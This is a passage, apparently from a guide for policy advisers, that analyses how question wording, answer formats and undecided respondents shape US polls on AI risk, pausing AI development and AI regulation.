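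Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a packet of articles warning of AI catastrophe, the "Doomsday" condition. Afterwards these readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but the change in their views on loss of control was inconclusive. The researchers compared the same people before and after reading, with no control group, and the questions on loss of control and safety testing differed between the two surveys. If the later questions on testing were harder to agree with, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. This problem cancels out in the comparison of human-like and plain language, because both groups answered the same two sets of questions.

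AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows how messy such effects can be. The research group asked Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In a first round of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, although many found the argument fairly compelling. If people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 80 tries. The researchers then noticed that they had listed counterarguments under each argument, and removed them for the main round of 500 people. In that round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

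AI Impacts didn't assign the counterarguments at random. It showed them to different people in a separate, tiny round, so the evidence is a comparison between two polls. Counterarguments may reverse the effect of arguments for AI risk, but this result doesn't prove it, as people often claim. The main round's control argument is more useful. It said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and of the eleven arguments it ranked third worst at raising people's estimates but third best at seeming compelling. Since respondents found a paragraph about music fairly compelling as an argument that AI threatens humanity, their ratings of arguments don't mean very much.

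Of the eleven arguments, the appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, was the least effective at raising estimates. Respondents read that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. Before reading anything, respondents' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. One reader suggested to AI Impacts that people were moving towards the lower number, which seems plausible. With about 45 people per argument, though, the ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

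Some messages do change support for policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects, and the positive account lowered support for regulation. The *Science Communication* article on AI's benefits reports no such effect, so the result may depend on which benefit people read about. Campaigners also compare messages, but to find out which ones mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports tests with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme for doing so. People can believe a message without being mobilised by it, so this result doesn't measure how many respondents think AI could escape control.

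These experiments suggest that changing the label or the style has little effect on answers, and that one-sided information has a modest effect that increases with the length of the information. They also suggest that attitudes to the technology change more easily than support for regulating it. An adviser should worry less about whether a poll used "AI" or "robots" than about what respondents read just before the question, including earlier questions in the same survey.

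### What people picture as "AI"

People can have different technologies in mind when they read the same term. In a separate experiment in the 2019 survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly showed each respondent one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten technologies used it. The term made a significant difference to the answers for nine of the technologies, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots. The exception was social robots that interact with people.

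This can be consistent with their finding that changing "AI" to "robots" hardly affected agreement about careful management, because people can picture quite different machines and still want them managed carefully. What they picture should matter more for a question about whether the machine could take over, since few people would expect that of a film recommender.

The level of AI capability described in a question also matters. Zhang and Dafoe asked the same respondents whether they supported developing AI and whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical person at almost all economically useful tasks. Support for high-level machine intelligence was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.04. Everybody answered both questions, so this wasn't a split ballot, and hearing one question could have influenced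 the answer to the other. The gap is still a reason not to use a poll on "AI" as evidence of what people think about superintelligence.

A replication from October 2025 suggests how much poll answers could depend on what respondents have in mind. Two well-known polls that year had seemed to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% said they didn't. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* put the Ipsos statement to 500 adults and used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking of when they answered.

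Most people had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT, while others had been thinking of voice assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. The larger divide was between those who had considered only AI's usefulness to individuals and the 36% who had also considered its effects on society, such as job losses and surveillance.

| What respondents had considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
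|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't assign people to think about society. Someone who already disliked AI would naturally mention job losses and surveillance when asked to explain a negative answer. The researchers also didn't repeat the Pew question, so their explanation for the contradiction is an inference. In their replication of the Ipsos result, only 20% disagreed, compared with 41% in the original. A different sample or set of answer options could explain the gap.

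A split ballot could settle the matter. The pollster would ask a random half of respondents to think about AI in their own lives and the other half to think about its effect on the country, then put the same statement to both. If what people consider causes differences in their answers, a poll's context could shift its headline figure even if the question's wording stayed the same. For example, if earlier questions on unemployment raised the share thinking about society from 36% to 60%, agreement would fall from 50% to about 43%.

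When a poll asks whether "AI" will harm humanity, a respondent thinking of a chatbot that drafts emails and one thinking of a military system can give opposite answers even if they agree about how dangerous each one is. Polls can reduce this problem by describing the system first, for example as more capable than any human and acting by itself, but the description itself may alarm respondents.

### Changing the policy itself

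Researchers can randomise the content of a policy as well as its wording. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between pairs of invented proposals with randomly chosen features. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would regulate, and whether the rules were national or international.

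People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first (about 56% to 44%). The other two features made a difference of only about 3 points each. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety when people chose directly between the two aims, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If the computer picked each proposal's features independently, half the pairs would have shared an aim, and safety would have won about 62% to 38% in the rest.

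The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. It also held for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and the other five publics preferred international rules. An American adviser can conclude that voters' preference for safety isn't limited to one phrase or one use of AI, but not that voters want a treaty. None of the proposals dealt with a system that escapes its developers' control, and respondents didn't have to weigh safety against losing money or jobs.

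The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight in its June poll ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings", and its methods note refers to "split-sample experiments". In a split sample, each version would have gone to only a fraction of the respondents. But the subgroup tables (AI Policy Institute, 2026) show that the question on a bill requiring safety tests before release, one of the eight, was answered by all 1,007 people. The toplines mark a smaller base wherever only some respondents got a question, and they don't mark one for any of the other seven, so it seems that everybody answered all eight.

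The eight questions also describe different policies. 59% supported having government experts test advanced models for national security risks, while 71% supported the bill requiring companies to run safety tests. Both questions gave arguments for and against. The 12-point gap could have come from who does the testing, the word "require", the bill question's warning about adversaries "exploiting unsafe American technology", or the order of the questions. The question about government experts was 11th in the survey and the one about the bill was 31st, after respondents had read repeatedly about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

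So the range doesn't measure how much wording matters, but it is still useful. On all eight of the AI Policy Institute's questions about oversight, at least 59% of likely voters were in favour and no more than 24% were opposed or preferred the alternative. Support that consistent is probably not the product of one clever phrase, though all eight questions came from the same sponsor.

### Choosing between wordings

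A split ballot can measure how much people's answers depend on the wording, but it can't identify the right wording. Rugg's figures of 54% and 75% were both accurate reports of how people answered when given different verbs, and there is no single true share who opposed free speech for enemies of democracy.

The same would be true of a test on loss of control. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with a single statement that more powerful AI brings "a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it. About 84% agreed. The first half presents the risk as a fact, and respondents who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it could give only one answer to both claims. Agree/disagree questions also tend to attract agreement whatever they contain. A pollster could give half the sample the full statement and the other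 half a neutral version: "Congress should address the possibility that people lose control of AI systems."

Suppose that 84% agreed with the full statement and 76% with the neutral one, in groups of 500 each. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so the 8-point gap would be too large to put down to chance. The stronger wording would have added about 8 points, but a large majority would have agreed without it. The 76% wouldn't automatically be the better estimate, though. Some people who had never thought about the subject might not understand the neutral version without an explanation of what losing control means, and the pollster would have to choose the wording of that explanation too.

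An adviser has to choose between versions of a question based on the decision the poll is meant to inform. If a bill would make it a crime to train a system above a certain size, the adviser should prefer the question that mentions a crime to one about whether companies "should" wait. If no bill exists yet, quoting the range across the versions is safer than picking one figure. When a sponsor says wording made no difference, the adviser can ask for the full text of each version, the number of people who read it, and the results for any versions the sponsor tried and left out.

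## Checking which answers were offered

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but in the next question they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The description of the ban was practically the same in both questions. An adviser who had seen only one of these results would have badly misjudged what voters wanted.

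Pollsters mostly use three formats for questions on AI policy, and each biases the results in a different way. They ask whether people agree with a single statement or support a single proposal, make people choose between stated alternatives, or offer a scale of several answers from one extreme to the other.

### Agreeing with a single statement

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. They probably do this partly out of politeness and partly out of haste, since thinking of one reason a statement might be true takes less effort than looking for objections.

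Schuman and Presser, who repeated the "forbid" and "allow" experiment in the 1970s, also tested for acquiescence, using a question about crime. In one random group, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In another, about 57% agreed with the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. The two shares add up to 117%, so at least roughly a sixth of people would have agreed with whichever statement they got. When another group had to choose between the two explanations, only 46% blamed individuals, so the agree/disagree format had made a minority view look like a majority one.

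An effect of that size is typical. Krosnick and Presser (2010), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, reviewed eight experiments that compared the two formats. On average, the share agreeing with a statement was 14 percentage points higher than the share choosing the same view in a forced choice.

The AI Policy Institute used the agree/disagree format for its three statements about keeping AI under control. In its poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch, 84% wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. Subtracting 14 points from each would leave 68% to 72%. That correction is crude, because the experiments dealt with other subjects and their results varied. Acquiescence probably didn't create these majorities, but it may have made solid majorities look nearly unanimous.

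A bigger problem is that respondents could agree without accepting any trade-off. The AI Policy Institute explains in its report that an off switch could mean controls on access to specialised chips, a way to withdraw or restrict a model already in use, or the ability to cut a data centre's power, but the survey question didn't specify any of these. The measures differ widely in what they would cost and whom they would affect, so the 86% figure doesn't help a legislator choose between them.

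Questions that ask people to support or oppose a proposal have the same weakness if they leave out the case against it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of US adults in July 2026 supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. A month earlier, the AI Policy Institute described a formal safety review before release and included opponents' warning that it could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control, and 65% supported it. The warning doesn't explain the whole 24-point gap, because "independent review" may sound better than a process designed in the White House, and the two firms sampled different populations. But the 65% figure is more useful to a legislator, because those respondents supported the policy after reading an argument against it.

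Acquiescence can also work against campaigners. Mousicos reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters in Bryson Gillette's latest poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined in the poll as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. If Bryson Gillette asked whether people supported or opposed building it, people who tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes would have sided with the companies. Real opposition could then be somewhat higher than 58%.

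### Choosing between two policies

A forced choice avoids most of this problem, because there is no single statement to agree with. But the result then depends heavily on which alternative is offered. The AI Policy Institute's June survey shows how much, because it compared three approaches to regulating AI in every possible pairing, and did the same for three approaches to data centres.

| Pairing | Chose the option named first | Chose the option named last | Not sure |
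|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory standards or ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Local data centre with safeguards or without | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| No local data centre or one without safeguards | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Local data centre with safeguards or none | 47% | 38% | 15% |

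Under "no regulation", only the users of an AI system would be responsible for illegal activity. Mandatory standards would make companies build in protection against extreme risks, including systems evading human control. The ban would make more powerful systems illegal until further research proved them safe.

Most voters preferred standards to both a ban and no regulation, which makes standards what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Most also preferred a ban to no regulation, so the majority ranking is consistent, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. If majority preferences had instead formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, a pollster could have made any of the three win by choosing which alternative to compare it with.

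The same figures limit how many voters can rank the ban first among the three options. Anyone who does must prefer it to standards, and only 21% did, so the maximum is 21%, or 34% if every voter who was unsure about that pairing leaned towards the ban. By the same reasoning, at most 8% can rank no regulation first. The figures also give a minimum for standards. The 78% and 66% who chose standards in the two pairings add up to 144%, so at least 44% of voters must have chosen them both times.

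Most of the voters who make up the 63% for a ban were therefore not asking for one. No more than 21% of voters chose the ban over standards, so at least 42%, two thirds of its apparent supporters, chose it over no regulation but not over standards. The institute similarly interprets the result as more a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a call for prohibition. A campaigner who quotes only the 63% omits that interpretation.

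Of the respondents, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, and 66% preferred standards to a ban, so at least 48% gave both answers. The two answers don't necessarily conflict. These respondents may have expected the standards to keep smarter systems under control, or objected to making it illegal to build anything more powerful than today's AI. A legislator who took the 82% as support for a ban would be wrong about at least half of them.

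### The same ban with a different rival

The option to keep data centres out of the respondent's community was worded identically in both its pairings. Support for it fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, when the rival option included safeguards, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by two thirds. Opposition to data centres may be firmer because people have local objections, such as noise and electricity bills, that rules for AI systems wouldn't address.

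The survey can't show which safeguard changed people's minds. The package covered safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, but also job protections such as retraining for workers. Someone could have changed their position because of the retraining, without thinking about loss of control.

Judging by the toplines, all 1,007 voters answered both versions, so the fall does not come from differences between two groups of respondents. It is also too large to be sampling error, since even with two separate groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be only about 6 points.

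The drawback is that voters saw the pairings one after another and could notice what had changed. Someone who had just rejected a data centre without rules might have seen the version with safeguards as a reasonable compromise, but might have rejected it if it had come first. The institute could have checked for this by giving each pairing to a different random group.

The institute's publicity overstates this result. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* refers to "majority support" for a data centre with safeguards, but the figure was 47%. It also states that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans would accept one, but those figures come from the pairing in which the only other choice was a data centre without safeguards. When voters could also choose to have no data centre, 54% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats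 chose the one with safeguards, and another 44% of Democrats chose to have none.

### Whether support survives every framing

The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters favour oversight however the question is framed, and that they chose standards even "with the counterargument attached". The second claim is wrong for the three pairings on AI regulation, none of which gives an argument against standards or mentions a cost. The option for standards names two disasters that the rules should prevent, AI-made bioweapons and AI escaping human control, while the option for no regulation lists no benefits. The 8% who chose no regulation therefore did so without being given any argument for it. The institute's polls in battleground states and districts apparently used a similar pairing, and it reports even more lopsided results there, with 81% for guardrails and 6% to 8% for no regulation.

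Giving people a reason to want fewer rules roughly triples the 8%, but those who want more rules still outnumber them by more than two to one. In the institute's other forced choices, 19% wanted the government to focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly, 22% preferred voluntary safety reviews, and 24% preferred standards led by the companies themselves. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, whose sponsor has no stake in regulation, gives a similar result. In August 2026, 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation and 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks.

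Support is weaker for working with other countries. The institute asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that they could slow American progress while China continued without restrictions. Respondents favoured the standards by 55% to 26%, and Republicans by 49% to 33%. The institute doesn't count this question among the eight it uses to show that support for oversight persists. Fox News found an even closer result in May 2026, when it made voters choose between coordinating AI regulation with other countries (51%) and acting independently (49%).

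The alternative offered also affects how divided the parties look. Fox News asked the same voters whether protecting the public interest should come first, and 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said yes. But about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. In the toplines of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation. That gap of 17 points, with a margin of error of about 10, is larger than the 11-point gap on export controls that the institute states was the survey's widest.

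So the institute's claim holds for federal oversight of AI companies, which won by a wide margin in every form the institute tried. The claim doesn't extend to a ban, and it is much less secure for an international agreement.

### Scales and their middle options

People who have no firm view, or don't want to seem extreme, tend to choose an answer near the middle of a scale. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, adding a middle option typically raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

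When a poll offers a middle option, the headline figure can depend on which side that option is counted with. The AI Policy Institute offered voters three positions on state laws about AI. Half chose the compromise, which would let states regulate until Congress passes its own law, while 20% would let states set their own rules and 16% would stop them from regulating. The institute adds the compromise to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. The institute's opponents could just as easily add it to the 16% and report that 66% want states to give way to Congress, now or later.

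Polls on the pace of AI give a better idea of how firm an opinion is, because the most popular answer is at one end of the scale. Three pollsters asked similar questions in 2026: Pew Research Center in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*), YouGov around the start of June (YouGov, 2026), and AP-NORC in October, as reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

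| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, October | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share answering "too fast" hardly changed over eight months, even though the September warnings about AI came between the last two polls. It also hardly depended on whether people could say they were unsure. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. In AP-NORC's poll, almost everyone chose one of the three positions, and the shares answering "about right" and "too slow" were higher than in Pew's. This would be expected if people without a view choose the middle answer when they can't say they are unsure, though the polls also differ in wording and date.

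Survey respondents tend to favor middle options, so a majority that still chooses "too fast" when one is offered is good evidence that Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI. But that answer doesn't show what they want done about it. Both people who want schools to have more time to adapt and people who want to shut down AI laboratories could choose it.

### How many people want to stop AI

Support for stopping AI development has ranged from 21% to more than two thirds across polls. The highest figure comes from the polling firm Data for Progress, which asked over 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence altogether (Common Dreams, September 2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight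 in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach, which is less drastic than a halt.

| Poll | What respondents considered | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI until there are rules, plus a ban on superintelligence | One proposal | Over two thirds agreed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | Two options | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
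| Bryson Gillette, October 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | One proposal | 58% opposed |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pausing because AI is already "good enough", or continuing for the benefits | Two options | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or one of two other courses | Four options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
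| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | Two options | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| CBS News, September 2026 | The pace of AI development | Slowing or stopping | Slowing preferred to stopping |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | Two options | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

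Support for stopping AI development varies between polls mainly because only some of them offered a milder option. In the four polls with the highest figures, people could only accept or reject a single proposal, or choose between stopping and carrying on. The Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, in which just under two thirds supported an immediate pause, also presented the pause on its own. Support for stopping was 21% when the AI Policy Institute offered standards as an alternative, and 30% when Quinnipiac University offered slowing down. CBS News summarized its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

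Quinnipiac's 30% may understate how many people would accept a stop, because "slow down" is the kind of moderate answer that attracts people without strong views. Without that option, the 47% who chose it would have had to answer differently, and the share for stopping could have been anywhere from 30% to 77%. Public First offered no middle option, and its 48% for a pause is within that range.

The proposals in the polls also differ in what they would stop. Someone can oppose superintelligence and still want better versions of today's chatbots, but the institute's ban would cover any system more powerful than those that existed in June 2026. Most of the proposals were temporary, but none of the questions gave a length of time. People who want to stop "until" AI is safe may expect that to take six months or thirty years. The 58% in Bryson Gillette's poll is weak evidence for a legal ban, because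 people can oppose what companies are doing without wanting the government to make it a crime.

In every one of these polls that let people choose to press on quickly, continue as before or leave AI unregulated, only a minority did so. The largest minority in the table is 31%, in Public First's poll. An adviser can safely report that most Americans want more caution than they think companies would show if left alone. Between a fifth and a third seem to prefer stopping to a milder alternative. The polls found more support for stopping only when they offered no milder option.

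### Costs the question leaves out

In the Fox News poll, 80% of voters chose the careful approach over the option that mentioned staying ahead of China. They could assume that the United States would be careful and keep its lead, so the result doesn't show that they would accept losing ground for the sake of safety. When Public First's cautious option included falling behind, only 43% chose it. The two polls took place nine months apart and sampled different populations, but a fall from 80% to 43% is hard to explain without the mention of falling behind.

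Asking people to rate goals separately doesn't show how they would trade one for another. In AP-NORC's October poll, Ortutay and Sanders report, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Those shares add up to about 125%, so at least roughly a quarter of adults must have rated both goals that highly. The poll doesn't show which goal those people would give up if the two conflicted.

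Many people may not know enough about the competition to weigh it. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China was more advanced, and 33% weren't sure. In the same survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. People in the last group give up very little by accepting a Chinese lead, so their support for caution doesn't show how they would react to losing something that mattered to them.

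Pollsters sometimes mention a downside that most respondents don't see as one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. But about 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and for them a slowdown is another reason to support the standards.

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a question that came closer to a real trade-off, because each option had a drawback. In the Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to move quickly and accept mistakes. But "breakthroughs" is vague, and a respondent could take it to mean a better phone. CBS News found the public optimistic about scientific advances from AI, so a question about delaying a cancer treatment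 by five years might produce a much closer result. None of the questions in the table mentions a loss that concrete.

Vague wording can also make the case for speed look stronger than it is. "Mistakes along the way" is a mild description if the mistake is an AI system that nobody can shut down. A fairer question would describe the most serious plausible downside of each option in equally concrete terms, such as a five-year delay to new medicines on one side and a greater chance of losing control of AI on the other. Such a question would still be hard to write, because experts disagree about how large either downside is, and any number in the question would influence the answers.

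### Leaving out "not sure"

Percentages from polls that offer "not sure" are not directly comparable with percentages from polls that don't. The AI Policy Institute offered it throughout its June survey, and between 9% and 22% of respondents chose it on the AI policy questions. Responses to the Fox News two-way questions added up to about 100%, so nearly everyone chose one of the two answers. CBS News/YouGov (2026) also left "not sure" out of the AI questions in their May survey.

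An adviser can compare two such polls by dropping the undecided and recalculating. In the institute's survey, 63% chose a ban over no regulation and 17% chose no regulation. Among the 80% who took a side, 79% chose the ban and 21% no regulation. That is almost the same as the 80% to 20% split in the Fox News poll of December 2025, although the published majorities are 17 points apart. The calculation assumes that undecided people would divide in the same way as everyone else if they had to choose, which they may not. If they had all chosen no regulation, the ban's lead would have shrunk from 46 points to 27.

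When a result is close, undecided respondents could change it. In Public First's question about falling behind other countries, about 20% chose neither position, more than three times the 6-point lead for safer systems. A poll with no "not sure" option would have pushed those people to pick a side, which might have changed which position led.

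## Checking whether respondents had an opinion to report

A non-attitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who had no opinion on the matter before the pollster raised it. Leaving out a "not sure" option pushes undecided people to pick a side, but some people pick one even when they could decline. Polls on loss of control probably collect many non-attitudes, because few people have had a reason to decide what governments should do about that risk.

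### Opinions about a law that never existed

In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati described an experiment in which they asked people about repealing the Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion. When the researchers explicitly offered people the chance to say they had no opinion, only about one in ten gave an opinion. YouGov later repeated the experiment in Britain. Jones reports in *The Spectator* that 18% offered a view on the imaginary act, and that men were twice as likely as women to do so.

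Those percentages show how willing people are to answer a question they know nothing about. They don't carry over to AI, because AI exists and nearly everyone has heard of it.

Random answers can't create a large majority, though. Suppose half of a sample have a real opinion on pausing AI and favour it by 70% to 30%. A third of the other half pick a side at random, and the rest say they don't know. Support among everyone who took a side is then 65% instead of 70%, so the random answers make the majority look smaller. Answers from people without an opinion can only produce a majority if they lean the same way, which might happen because of acquiescence, a slanted question or a widely shared mood.

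The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from interviewing the same people more than once. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) compared Americans' answers to the same questions over two and four years. On some issues the answers were so inconsistent that people seemed to respond "almost as if at random", in the words of the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

Converse's argument depended on how the inconsistency changed with time. A correlation of 1 between two interviews means that the first answer predicts the second perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help at all. If people's opinions drift gradually, the correlation should keep falling, for example from 0.5 after two years to about 0.25 after four. Converse found that answers about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business were correlated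 about as strongly after four years as after two. We would expect this if some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random each time, because random answers are as unrelated after two years as after four.

Critics pointed out that a bad question would produce the same pattern. If everybody has a fixed opinion but interprets a vague question differently each time, the correlation will also be low and stay flat. According to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the dispute over whether to blame citizens without preferences or researchers with poor questions is still unsettled. Researchers can make progress by asking several questions on the same subject and averaging each person's answers. Averaging cancels much of the noise from a badly worded question, but it can't create a stable opinion in someone who has none.

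### Answers from whatever comes to mind

The political scientist John Zaller proposed an explanation somewhere between the two. People pick up arguments from politicians and the news, keep the ones that fit their existing values, and answer a pollster using whichever ones come to mind at that moment. Most people can therefore hold conflicting thoughts about AI without having combined them into an opinion.

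A person might have ten thoughts about AI, six worried and four hopeful, and answer a poll according to the majority of whichever three come to mind. This person would sound worried two times in three. A second interview would have a 44% chance of producing the opposite answer to the first, even if the person's thoughts hadn't changed. If everyone in the country were like this, every poll would find that about 67% were worried. That result would be stable and reflect something true about the public, even though individual answers were unreliable.

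Some evidence suggests that Americans do hold conflicting thoughts about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Both can be true, but a question that reminded people only of the harms would probably get a different result from one that reminded them only of the benefits.

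Zaller's account also implies that people take their arguments from the politicians they trust. For example, Rutgers University found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, with a Republican president who opposed slowing AI down, the figures were 44% and 56%, respectively. The overall figure was 46% both times, so anyone who looked only at that would have missed the shift.

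The parties didn't divide in the same way over regulation. In the August survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. This fits the main reply to the theory of non-attitudes, which is that a vague answer can still express a stable general disposition. Someone who has never thought about AI takeover may have a settled view that people should be careful with powerful technology and apply it sensibly to a question about AI. GovAI found that Americans still agreed about careful management several years later, which supports this reply. Zaller has also moved some way towards it, conceding that the original theory understated the force of opinions which "elites cannot easily shape" and which people may struggle to put into words for a pollster.

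A general disposition isn't enough for a legislator to choose between policies. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe. At least 37% therefore supported both, although companies can't slow development and pause it at the same time. These respondents may have used both answers to express a general wish for caution, without meaning to endorse either plan in particular.

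It is also easier for voters to stay cautious about AI while the parties aren't fighting over it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. If one party backed a pause and the other campaigned against it, Zaller's theory suggests that many voters would follow their own party, as they seem to have done on confidence in AI.

### What people know about AI risk

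Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI. The Observatory counts people as aware of the risk if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology".

| Survey | Named AI or similar |
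|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The latest figure comes from *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which followed what its author calls the "rogue AI summer". Each survey had only about 300 respondents, all from Prolific, so the margin of error on the 34% is at least 5 points. The 10-point rise since December 2025 is larger than the roughly 7 points that chance could easily produce, but the samples are too small to confirm the author's tentative view that awareness is growing faster than before. Some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and the author doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

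The question is better evidence of whether AI comes to mind when people think about extinction than of whether they are "aware" of the risk. A person who has heard the case for AI risk and rejects it will leave AI off the list and count as unaware. Someone else might put AI third while thinking extinction extremely unlikely from any cause. It is still useful to know whether people think of AI unprompted, because a closed question mentions it for them. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If both figures were right for the whole public, at least 39% of adults would express that concern when a pollster raised it but wouldn't name AI unprompted.

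The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 45% of Americans felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share using AI tools to research topics rose from 37% to 51%.

Rutgers University found that adults had become more confident in their understanding of AI but knew little about it. Some 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, they scored 48% on average, while someone guessing every time would expect to score 50%. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them thought they understood the basics. If respondents could skip statements or say they were unsure, and those responses counted as wrong, the scores are not as poor as they look. Either way, daily use seems to make people feel much better informed while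 raising their scores by only about one percentage point.

Using AI has mostly taught people about its everyday failings. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 74% knew that AI can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded right. But 42% agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who agreed could still have worried about future systems, but they can't have had a very developed idea of how people might lose control of the current ones. However, the survey came before most of the publicity about rogue agents.

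### The Future of Life Institute's survey

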